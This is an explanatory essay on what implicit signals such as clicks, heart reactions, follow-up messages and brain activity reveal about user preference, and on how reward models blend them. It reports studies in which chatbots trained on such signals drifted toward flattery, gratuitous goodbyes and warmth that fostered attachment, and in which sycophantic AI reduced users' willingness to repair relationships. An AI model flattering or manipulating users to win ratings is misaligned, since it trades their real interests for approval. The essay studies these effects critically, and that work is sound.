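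## What do clicks, reactions and other implicit signals capture?

Many people never rate a chatbot's advice. The rug's owner might read it, ask whether white vinegar would work instead, and close the app when her guests arrive. A developer can record these actions without asking her anything. Unlike a paid annotator, she has a real stain to remove, but the developer still has to infer which state of mind led to her actions.

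### Clicks, long sessions and return visits

People click before they see the content, so a click can't show that they liked it. They may click because a cue attracts them, because they expect to enjoy the content or because they are deliberately seeking information. They also click out of curiosity about things that may be unpleasant, and negative words in headlines attract clicks.

People decide how long to stay while they are using the chatbot, so enjoyment can affect session length. But a session can also be long because the user keeps wanting to continue after they stop enjoying it, or because their problem still isn't solved. A user who gets the right answer immediately may have a very short session. The chatbot's style also affects session length, since a reply that ends in a question invites another message.

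A return visit is better evidence of satisfaction, because the person has already had a chance to enjoy or regret the last one. But she may come back because her employer pays for the tool, a notification caught her eye, or she is addicted to using it. It is also hard to tell which earlier replies brought her back.

Social media companies have long used signals like these. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten most recent tweets from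 accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The recent tweets serve as a baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Compared with this baseline, the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward their authors' political opponents (0.24). They made readers feel angrier (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm favoured emotionally charged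 and toxic tweets.

The survey question measures deliberate desire, perhaps mixed with approval, rather than enjoyment. Someone could laugh at a spiteful joke about a politician and still say she would rather not see such jokes.

Stated preferences have their own biases. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have been happy to see.

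"Engagement" also combines actions that may express different states. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values found in the posts that the algorithm promoted and that participants engaged with. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

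| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Participants liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Participants replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| The algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to confront a post, so a reply may show approach motivation without approval. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies still get that much weight, an algorithm could learn to show people more posts that they argue with.

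The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions they analysed. Reposts are also public, so their high correlations may partly reflect the values people want others to see. But the comparison suggests that adding up likes and replies as "engagement" can hide the difference between endorsing a post and attacking it.

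### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chatbot to get more of these hearts. They call hearts an implicit signal because users give them unprompted, although a heart is a more deliberate message than a click.

The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They judged its relation to satisfaction partly by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. If a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These figures are adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they are still correlations,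 and people who start out enthusiastic may both give hearts and come back. Retention is also a form of engagement, so we can't tell from its link with hearts whether people return out of enjoyment or habit.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that a reward model would have enough of them to learn from. This model, called P[Love], takes a reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as input and estimates the probability of a heart. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. But it treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, even if the user loved the reply or had never discovered the heart button.

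P[Love] predicts hearts well. It scores a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving P[Love] a different weight in each. All three also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' comparisons. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

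| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

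Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the gaps between them are more informative than the percentages. If the helpfulness scores are on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply to the most heart-driven version's about 56% of the time. The loss is real, but smaller than readers might assume from the 16% figure.

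The version optimized most strongly for hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, including a user typing gibberish, because users often give a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. They also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length.

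A heart could express pleasure at a kind reply, approval of a correct one, or courtesy, as when someone hearts a friend's last text to avoid writing another. When Han and colleagues read through hearted replies, they found encouraging messages, warm endings and factual answers that seemed correct to users. But P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so if some users were approving of accuracy, the model mostly failed to learn that. The researchers conclude that, used alone, P[Love] would give too much weight to a narrow quality, mainly positive tone.

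Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is a large part of what people come for. This pattern fits liking better than approval. Hearts are weak evidence of wanting, at least at that moment, because users give many of them as they leave. Training on session length might have had the opposite effect on the chatbot's style, since follow-up questions keep people talking and goodbyes don't. Either measure could be called "user satisfaction", but a chatbot can't maximise both. In the live test, the team counted hearts but didn't ask people whether they had enjoyed the conversation more, and it leaves training on retention or trust to future work.

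### What the next message shows

A user's next message usually contains more information than a heart reaction. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They first used a language model to classify 10,000 of these messages by the user's attitude to the previous reply. The model labelled about 82% as showing no clear attitude, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

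That imbalance doesn't mean most users were unhappy. A user whose problem is solved may have no reason to write again, while one with broken code has to say what is wrong to get it fixed.

The researchers then used the language model to label messages in more detail. After they dropped the remaining unclear cases, they had about 186,000 examples with labels from 1 to 4.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
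|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the reply | "You didn't answer my question." |
| 2 | Points out a mistake | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| 3 | Builds on the reply with enthusiasm | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Says thanks or that the problem is solved | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The labelling instructions sensibly warn against assuming that users are satisfied because they stay on topic. But to get a 3, a positive label, a message has to show clear positive emotion as well as extend the conversation. "How does this apply to Y?" counts as neutral, but it can become a 3 if the user adds "That's helpful". An effusive user will therefore supply many positive labels and a terse one very few, even if both find the replies equally useful. The enthusiasm might express liking, approval or good manners.

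The four labels also put different mental states on one scale. A complaint that the reply used the wrong programming language is a judgement that the reply failed. Thanks may express approval or relief, while an excited question suggests that the person wants more. Ranking thanks above the excited question assumes that a person who ends the conversation is more satisfied than one who continues it.

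The reward model turns these labels into a score by estimating the chance that the label y will be higher than 1, 2 and 3:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose one reply is equally likely to get a 1 or a 4. Its probabilities of getting more than 1, 2 and 3 are each 0.5, so its score is 2.5. Another reply is equally likely to get a 2 or a 3. Its probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so its score is also 2.5. The scores are the same even though the first reply either infuriates people or solves their problem, while the second gets a mixture of corrections and keen questions.

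Some labels don't come from the user's reaction. If a message is unclear, the instructions let the language model base the label on the quality of the reply, assigning positive engagement if it is excellent or rejection if it is poor. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels came from this rule. They also reclassified about 12,310 unclear messages as positive because the user had sent a similar, positive message within two turns. This assumption had held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked.

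The researchers also overrode 572 complaints from users about a chatbot refusing harmful requests, equal to about 0.3% of the final number of examples. Without this step, the smaller of their two reward models recognised proper refusals only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%, while its accuracy at favouring helpful replies to harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%. User behaviour alone couldn't have settled which complaints should count.

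The resulting reward models were good at detecting errors. On the hard part of one benchmark, which tests whether a model can ignore superficial style, the larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It was slightly worse than the best of them at predicting which responses people would choose (62.5% against 64.6%). This makes sense if most of the clear feedback in the data consists of complaints about mistakes. Follow-up complaints seem to be a much better measure of disapproval than hearts are of approval.

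The researchers also tested whether the reward model could predict users' reactions in new conversations. They first checked the negative reactions by hand and discarded those that seemed to reflect personal preference rather than a poor reply. This makes the test a fair check on quality, but it removes the cases that would show whether the model had learned what individual people like.

### When AI judges and voters disagree

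When a user's reaction to a reply is unclear, using an AI's opinion instead assumes that the two would usually agree. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, give a reason to doubt this. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then divided the answers into four levels of engagement.

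For 900 of the questions, they took one real answer at each of the four levels and asked language models to write answers aimed at the same levels. One of these models, DeepSeek, also scored every answer for logic (claims, evidence and explanation), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (such as memorable phrasing). Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions.

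When the language models wrote for higher engagement, they added explanations and evidence. In DeepSeek's answers, logic correlated with the target engagement level at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In real answers, its correlation with votes was almost zero or slightly negative. Expression correlated with votes at about 0.2, which leaves most of the variation in votes unexplained. Of four AI judges that ranked the real answers, three did no better than chance, and Claude's ranking correlated weakly with the votes, at 0.18.

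The study's human test complicates the conclusion that AI judges don't know what people prefer. One hundred university students compared AI answers with real ones and said which they would "prefer to like or endorse". They thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of pairs, but chose the ordinary AI answer in 60%. Zhang and colleagues also had a model rewrite AI answers to remove excessive explanation. The rewritten answers won 67% of their comparisons, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the rewriting may not have helped.

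Students comparing two answers therefore often chose the heavily explained kind that voters didn't particularly reward. One possible reason is that website readers vote for what moves or amuses them, while study participants think about which answer is better. Votes also depend on who wrote an answer, when it appeared and how many people saw it. The wording of the students' question, "like or endorse", leaves the reason unclear because it combines two states. A student who enjoyed one answer but approved of the other had to decide which part of the question to answer.

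### Gaze and brain signals

People can't easily fake bodily measurements out of politeness, but these measurements can still be ambiguous. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added eye-tracking features to a reward model and found that it predicted human choices more accurately. Wanting involves attention, so gaze could be evidence of wanting, but a reader may linger on a sentence because it delights her or because she can't understand it. The method also uses model-generated eye-tracking data, so better predictions don't necessarily reflect where the people who made the choices had looked.

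Some researchers have tried to train robots with brain signals. When a person sees something go wrong, EEG can detect a response called an error-related potential. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), this response is automatic and correlates with people's judgements of what a machine is doing. Many earlier systems classified it only as "error" or "no error", and many needed recalibrating for each user.

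An error signal is closer to disapproval than to dislike or a lack of wanting, but it comes before any reflection. A chess player may at first react to her opponent's strange move as a blunder, then realise on reflection that it was brilliant.

Some newer work uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood flow. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes matching these signals to how well an AI agent performs, as a first step toward training with them. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses them to train robots, so that people can give feedback without speaking or moving. In both, the signal stands in for a person's judgment of performance, but someone watching a robot do its job well might still be bored.

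The best evidence that brain activity contains information ratings don't capture comes from forecasting what large groups will do. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they looked at 36 proposals for documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They decided whether to fund each one, knowing that one decision would be carried out with real money, and afterwards rated how much they liked each proposal. Weeks later, the researchers checked which films had reached their funding targets on Kickstarter.

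Participants' ratings and choices together predicted these outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, no better than chance. A model using activity in selected brain areas reached 59.1%, and only the nucleus accumbens contributed significantly. Ratings were better at predicting what the participants themselves would fund, with 86.4% accuracy compared with 57.8% for the brain areas. People gave the ratings after choosing, which may have brought the two into line, but the difference is large enough to favor asking a user over scanning her brain to predict her own choices.

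A second experiment gave similar results, with 61.1% accuracy from brain activity and 55.8% from ratings and choices. But 22 of the 36 films failed to reach their funding targets, so always predicting failure would also have been 61.1% accurate. The statistical link between accumbens activity and funding is more convincing than this accuracy figure.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation. They divide the value that a person places on an option into a part she shares with other people and a part of her own:

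U = V_shared + V_own

A tennis fan may fund a film about tennis because V_own is high, but that is weak evidence of what anyone else will do. The researchers think that early emotional responses in the accumbens mainly reflect V_shared, while later deliberation adds V_own. They tested this by using earlier brain scans to predict the choices of new online samples, including 2,956 people who saw the crowdfunding proposals. In this sample, the scanned participants' accumbens activity predicted the choices of both the quarter most like them demographically and the quarter least like them, while their own choices predicted only those of the most similar quarter.

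This activity came before the choice, and nobody had seen the films, so it can't have reflected enjoyment of them. Even the "liking" ratings were partly forecasts. The activity could reflect wanting, or excitement about what a film might be like. A scan of blood flow can't distinguish the dopamine and opioid processes that the rat experiments separated within the same region. The activity predicted funding, and people can fund a film they never enjoy watching.

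Brain signals can also predict outcomes that aren't preferences. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021) reports that activity in the anterior insula forecast turning points in share prices, although participants' own choices did not. The predictions can also be very weak. *Your Brain on the Movies* describes an earlier study in which EEG responses to film trailers explained less than 2% of the variation in either individual preferences or box-office success.

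### When behaviour is better evidence than an answer

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because people may say what they think researchers want to hear. There is a good case for doing the same with chatbots, because users know what they need and are the ones affected by a bad answer. Users also far outnumber annotators. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training data, feedback from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

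Behaviour can also show preferences that people can't report, as it did with the cocaine users and their two buttons. But their behaviour gave no reason to think that they would enjoy more cocaine or be glad to have it.

Implicit signals are most useful when something besides the behaviour helps to explain it. The message "This code doesn't run" is good evidence of a failure because the user has said what went wrong. A long session or a heart reaction comes with no such explanation. Asking a few users why they stayed or tapped the heart would help to interpret the behaviour of the rest.

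Companies may also have a commercial reason to survey their users. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking algorithm can improve retention. If so, survey answers help predict whether people will come back in a way that clicks alone don't, since someone can click on a lot one evening and decide the next day to stop using the platform.

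## Does the answer change when people use the same AI for weeks?

Most of the feedback described so far records one reaction to one reply or conversation. People may feel differently later, once a chatbot's novelty has worn off or they have found out whether its advice worked. A developer who collects only immediate ratings won't see the change.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

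Everyone talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies toward a trait. They scaled the vector to five strengths, from −1 to +1. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations.

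After every conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. Each Friday they also answered questions about attachment, such as whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Rating | Warm models' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | 5.4 |
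| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad at the end of the week's conversations, average | 6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future, end of the month | 5.8 |

The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the cold models more engaging as they got used to them.

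The +0.5 warmth setting was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, and people liked the warmer +1 setting less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models for warmth, and the median for those released in 2025 was about +0.28.

The researchers assessed depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and found no difference between the warm and cold groups. For emotional health, they could rule out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Warm models slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. People who talked about their emotions found the first session more engaging than those who talked about policy, but had slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month (by 0.06 standard deviations).

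In the researchers' tests, a model steered toward warmth also flattered users and agreed with them much more, so we can't tell from the trial whether people responded to friendliness or to agreement.

### Is this wanting without liking?

Kirk and colleagues draw on the addiction research described earlier and interpret their results as wanting separating from liking. For each participant, they estimated whether liking (the combined ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and wanting (sadness at parting) rose or fell over the month.

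| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Warm models increased the share of people in this group by about four percentage points compared with cold models (p = 0.025, one-sided test). Warm models combined with emotional topics increased it by about nine points compared with cold models and policy debates. Because the researchers assigned models and topics at random, these differences are better evidence than the size of the group.

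The 23.0% is hard to interpret by itself because even a tiny rise or fall determined which group a participant was put in. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have shown both by chance. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking mostly moved together, as they usually do.

It's also doubtful that sadness at parting measures wanting in the neuroscientists' sense, which is incentive salience. People are often sad on the last day of a holiday because they enjoyed it. Incentive salience would be clearer if people opened the app whenever they saw its icon, or kept talking for longer than they had planned. The trial gave them little chance to do either, since the researchers set the schedule and paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses to keep to it. The weekly question closest to wanting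 asked whether people wished they could bring their problems or decisions to the AI outside the scheduled sessions. The researchers combined it with a question about using the AI's information or advice, and warm models raised the combined score by only 2.7 points.

The question about seeking companionship in future measures an intention, which is closer to deliberate desire. A month of warm conversation increased that intention, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. This matters for the design of companion apps, whether or not the intention comes from a craving.

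The measure of liking has a similar problem. A reader may find a thriller engaging because they can't put it down, so a rating from "boring" to "engaging" may capture wanting as well as liking. If it does, some of the reported decline in liking could be a decline in wanting.

Sadness at parting rose in every group by an average of 1.9 points a week, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model. Much of it may have been a reaction to the end of the study rather than attachment growing all month. The gap between warm and cold models grew by less than one point a week (p = 0.045).

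The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. On average, the goodbye rate didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models (p = 0.39). Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but were also fairly common with the coldest one. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

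Some people probably said these goodbyes out of politeness. But those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 points versus 36), so the sadness question seems to measure something that affects behaviour. The trial gives good evidence that warm AI leaves people more attached to it and that first impressions exaggerate its appeal, but much weaker evidence that wanting increased relative to liking.

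### Flattery after one conversation

Flattery might produce a larger gap between immediate and later judgements than warmth does, because it can change what people do next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past, such as a time they had excluded someone, for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read one reply that either took their side or didn't.

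People gave the flattering replies 9–15% higher ratings for quality. In the live conversations, they said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering AI again for similar questions. But they also became more convinced that they were right, and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

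Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them probably approved of its advice rather than knowingly choosing pleasure over good advice. Someone who hears from a seemingly neutral adviser that she treated her sister fairly has no reason to give the adviser a low score. She might find a reason when she next sees her sister, but the experiment ended before then, and it measured intentions and letters rather than what people did afterwards.

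The experiments also compared a flattering AI only with a critical one, not a neutral one, so people may have rated the critical AI lower because it annoyed them. The researchers found it hard to create a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as quiet agreement.

### Flattery over three weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. For the neutral version, a second AI removed any validating language from the replies. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, about situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

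After each session, people who used the flattering AI felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, while the other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. Although they rated their sessions higher, flattered participants were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before.

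The ratings favoured the flattering AI throughout because they were about the AI, so asking the same question more often wouldn't have revealed the problem. To find it, the researchers had to ask about participants' friends and families.

Some of these results conflict with the British trial, where people felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by warm models, and never found the warm models more helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4o, and designed their AI to agree with people rather than to befriend them. All their conversations were about personal dilemmas, whereas half of the British participants debated policy. Whichever difference matters most, we can't assume that all kinds of appeal fade with use.

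In a separate experiment, 500 people had three short conversations, one with each style of AI, and picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The flattering AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking people which AI they want to keep talking to is closer to measuring desire than asking them to rate quality. The result suggests that a comparison of chatbots can favour flattery even when people don't think its advice is better.

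### After acting on the advice

The experiments on flattery didn't follow people long enough to see whether the advice they received worked, but records of real conversations sometimes show what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the lead researchers worked. They used the term for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really her own, or acting against her values. For example, a user might ask Claude what to say to her boyfriend at every step of an argument and send each reply word for word.

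Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder risks were more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

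| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against her own values | Well below average |

The last row includes people who had sent a message drafted by Claude and come back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers compared different conversations, not earlier and later ratings from the same people, so the table doesn't show that people approve of such help at first and regret it once they have acted on it. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one of the signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice are likely to give it a thumbs-down.

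Someone who sent the message and was pleased with the result would stay in the first row, and so would someone who regretted sending it but never told Claude. We therefore can't tell from the study how often users later regret something they gave a thumbs-up. It does show that users don't generally give risky conversations lower ratings.

The middle row is in some ways more worrying. Some users came to believe in conspiracies and cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of those beliefs, and most who acted on such beliefs still held them. Acting on bad advice doesn't change people's ratings if they never find out it was bad, so a developer who waited a month before asking these users for feedback might still get a thumbs-up.

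Users' approval doesn't automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models (another name for reward models), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew. The preference model didn't favour these replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

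### Rating a reply and judging a habit

A user can also change her mind because she considers her use as a whole. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to donate their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in total. A program then showed each person how often they had asked AI for a judgement or decision on a personal matter, rather than for help thinking it through.

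Two-thirds of the participants expressed surprise. Only 12 had correctly named their most common kind of request beforehand. After seeing the results, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, and 4 said less. When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgements and decisions.

This is approval, or lack of approval, of a habit, like the late-night user's judgement of her own routine. But the sample was small, and a report that separates asking for decisions from thinking things through may have suggested to people which one they ought to prefer. The researchers also didn't ask participants to rate individual replies, so we don't know whether the 23 who wanted to cut down would have rated them poorly.

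A developer can learn some things from a rating made straight after one conversation. In the British trial, the warm and cold models scored about the same as each other on helpfulness, both in the first session and a month later. The warm models were rated more engaging throughout, but their lead shrank from 11 points after the first session to 4 by the end. That difference could change a decision, because a developer might accept some extra attachment for a lead of 11 points but not for a lead of 4.

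A user who rates advice immediately can't take account of an apology she never ends up making or a habit she hasn't yet formed. If she rates it later, she can, but her rating may also depend on luck. A message Claude helped write might have been sensible even if the boyfriend took it badly. None of these studies asked the same people to rate the same advice when they received it and again after acting on it, so we don't yet know how often the two ratings would differ.

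## What does a reward model learn when it treats these signals as one?

A reward model gives each response a single score, which has to fit every label, whether the label came from a careful judgement, a craving, or relief that some advice happened to work. When these states favour different responses, which response scores higher depends on how common each state is in the data, and the developer may not know that.

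### Two answers to a runner

Suppose a man asks a chatbot why his knee hurts after running. A plain answer tells him to rest for a week, replace his old shoes and see a physiotherapist if the pain continues. An alluring answer starts by mentioning a mistake that "almost every runner makes", tells a story about an Olympic athlete and gives the advice only at the end. Raters approve more of the plain answer but feel more drawn to the alluring one.

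To put made-up numbers on this, take the alluring answer's value minus the plain answer's, on the scale that the Bradley–Terry formula uses for scores. For approval the difference is −1, and for pull it is +2. The formula turns a difference of −1 into a 26.9% chance that a rater picks the alluring answer, and a difference of +2 into an 88.1% chance. If 60% of labels express approval and 40% express pull, the alluring answer's share of wins is:

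0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.514

Most labels express approval, and these usually favour the plain answer. The alluring answer still wins 51.4% of comparisons because the labels that express pull are more one-sided.

The reward model receives only the wins and losses. To match a 51.4% win rate, it must score the alluring answer higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.514/0.486), or about 0.055. That looks like a tie, but the next stage of training can turn it into a clear preference. The policy learns to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β × KL. Here KL measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from where they started, and β is the weight of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, the odds between two responses change as follows:

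new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

With β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(0.055/0.05), or about 3. A chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before training would now give the alluring one three times out of four. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in this way. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β means stronger optimisation in their formulas.)

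If every label had expressed approval, the gap would have been −1 and the multiplier would have been exp(−20), so the chatbot would almost never have given the alluring answer.

The result is also sensitive to the mix of labels. In this example, the plain answer wins if fewer than about 38% of labels express pull. At 35%, the trained chatbot gives the plain answer about four times in five. A developer could therefore reverse the chatbot's behaviour by collecting slightly more feedback late at night, even if no rater changed her mind about either answer. With only 1,000 comparisons, chance alone could also reverse it, because the win rate would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

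### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model. This can include who the rater is, which instructions she followed or what mistakes she made. The definition also covers whether she was expressing approval, desire or approach motivation.

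They proved that Bradley–Terry training combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda reintroduced in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

Halpern and colleagues prove that the response with the higher Borda count gets the higher score. When training has finished, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

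The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses and that each response can have any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and have to generalise from one response to similar ones, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

With two responses, the Borda count picks whichever wins more often. A third response can change the result. Suppose the runner's chatbot also produces a rambling imitation of the alluring answer and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that labels expressing the same state always agree. The order by approval is plain, alluring, rambling, and the order by pull is alluring, rambling, plain. As before, 60% of the labels express approval and 40% express pull.

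| | Against plain | Against alluring | Against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Alluring | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer beats each of the others, but the alluring one scores highest because it always beats its rambling imitation. Without that imitation in the data, the plain answer would have scored highest. This matters because language models tend to produce many variations on the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of variations can affect the scores.

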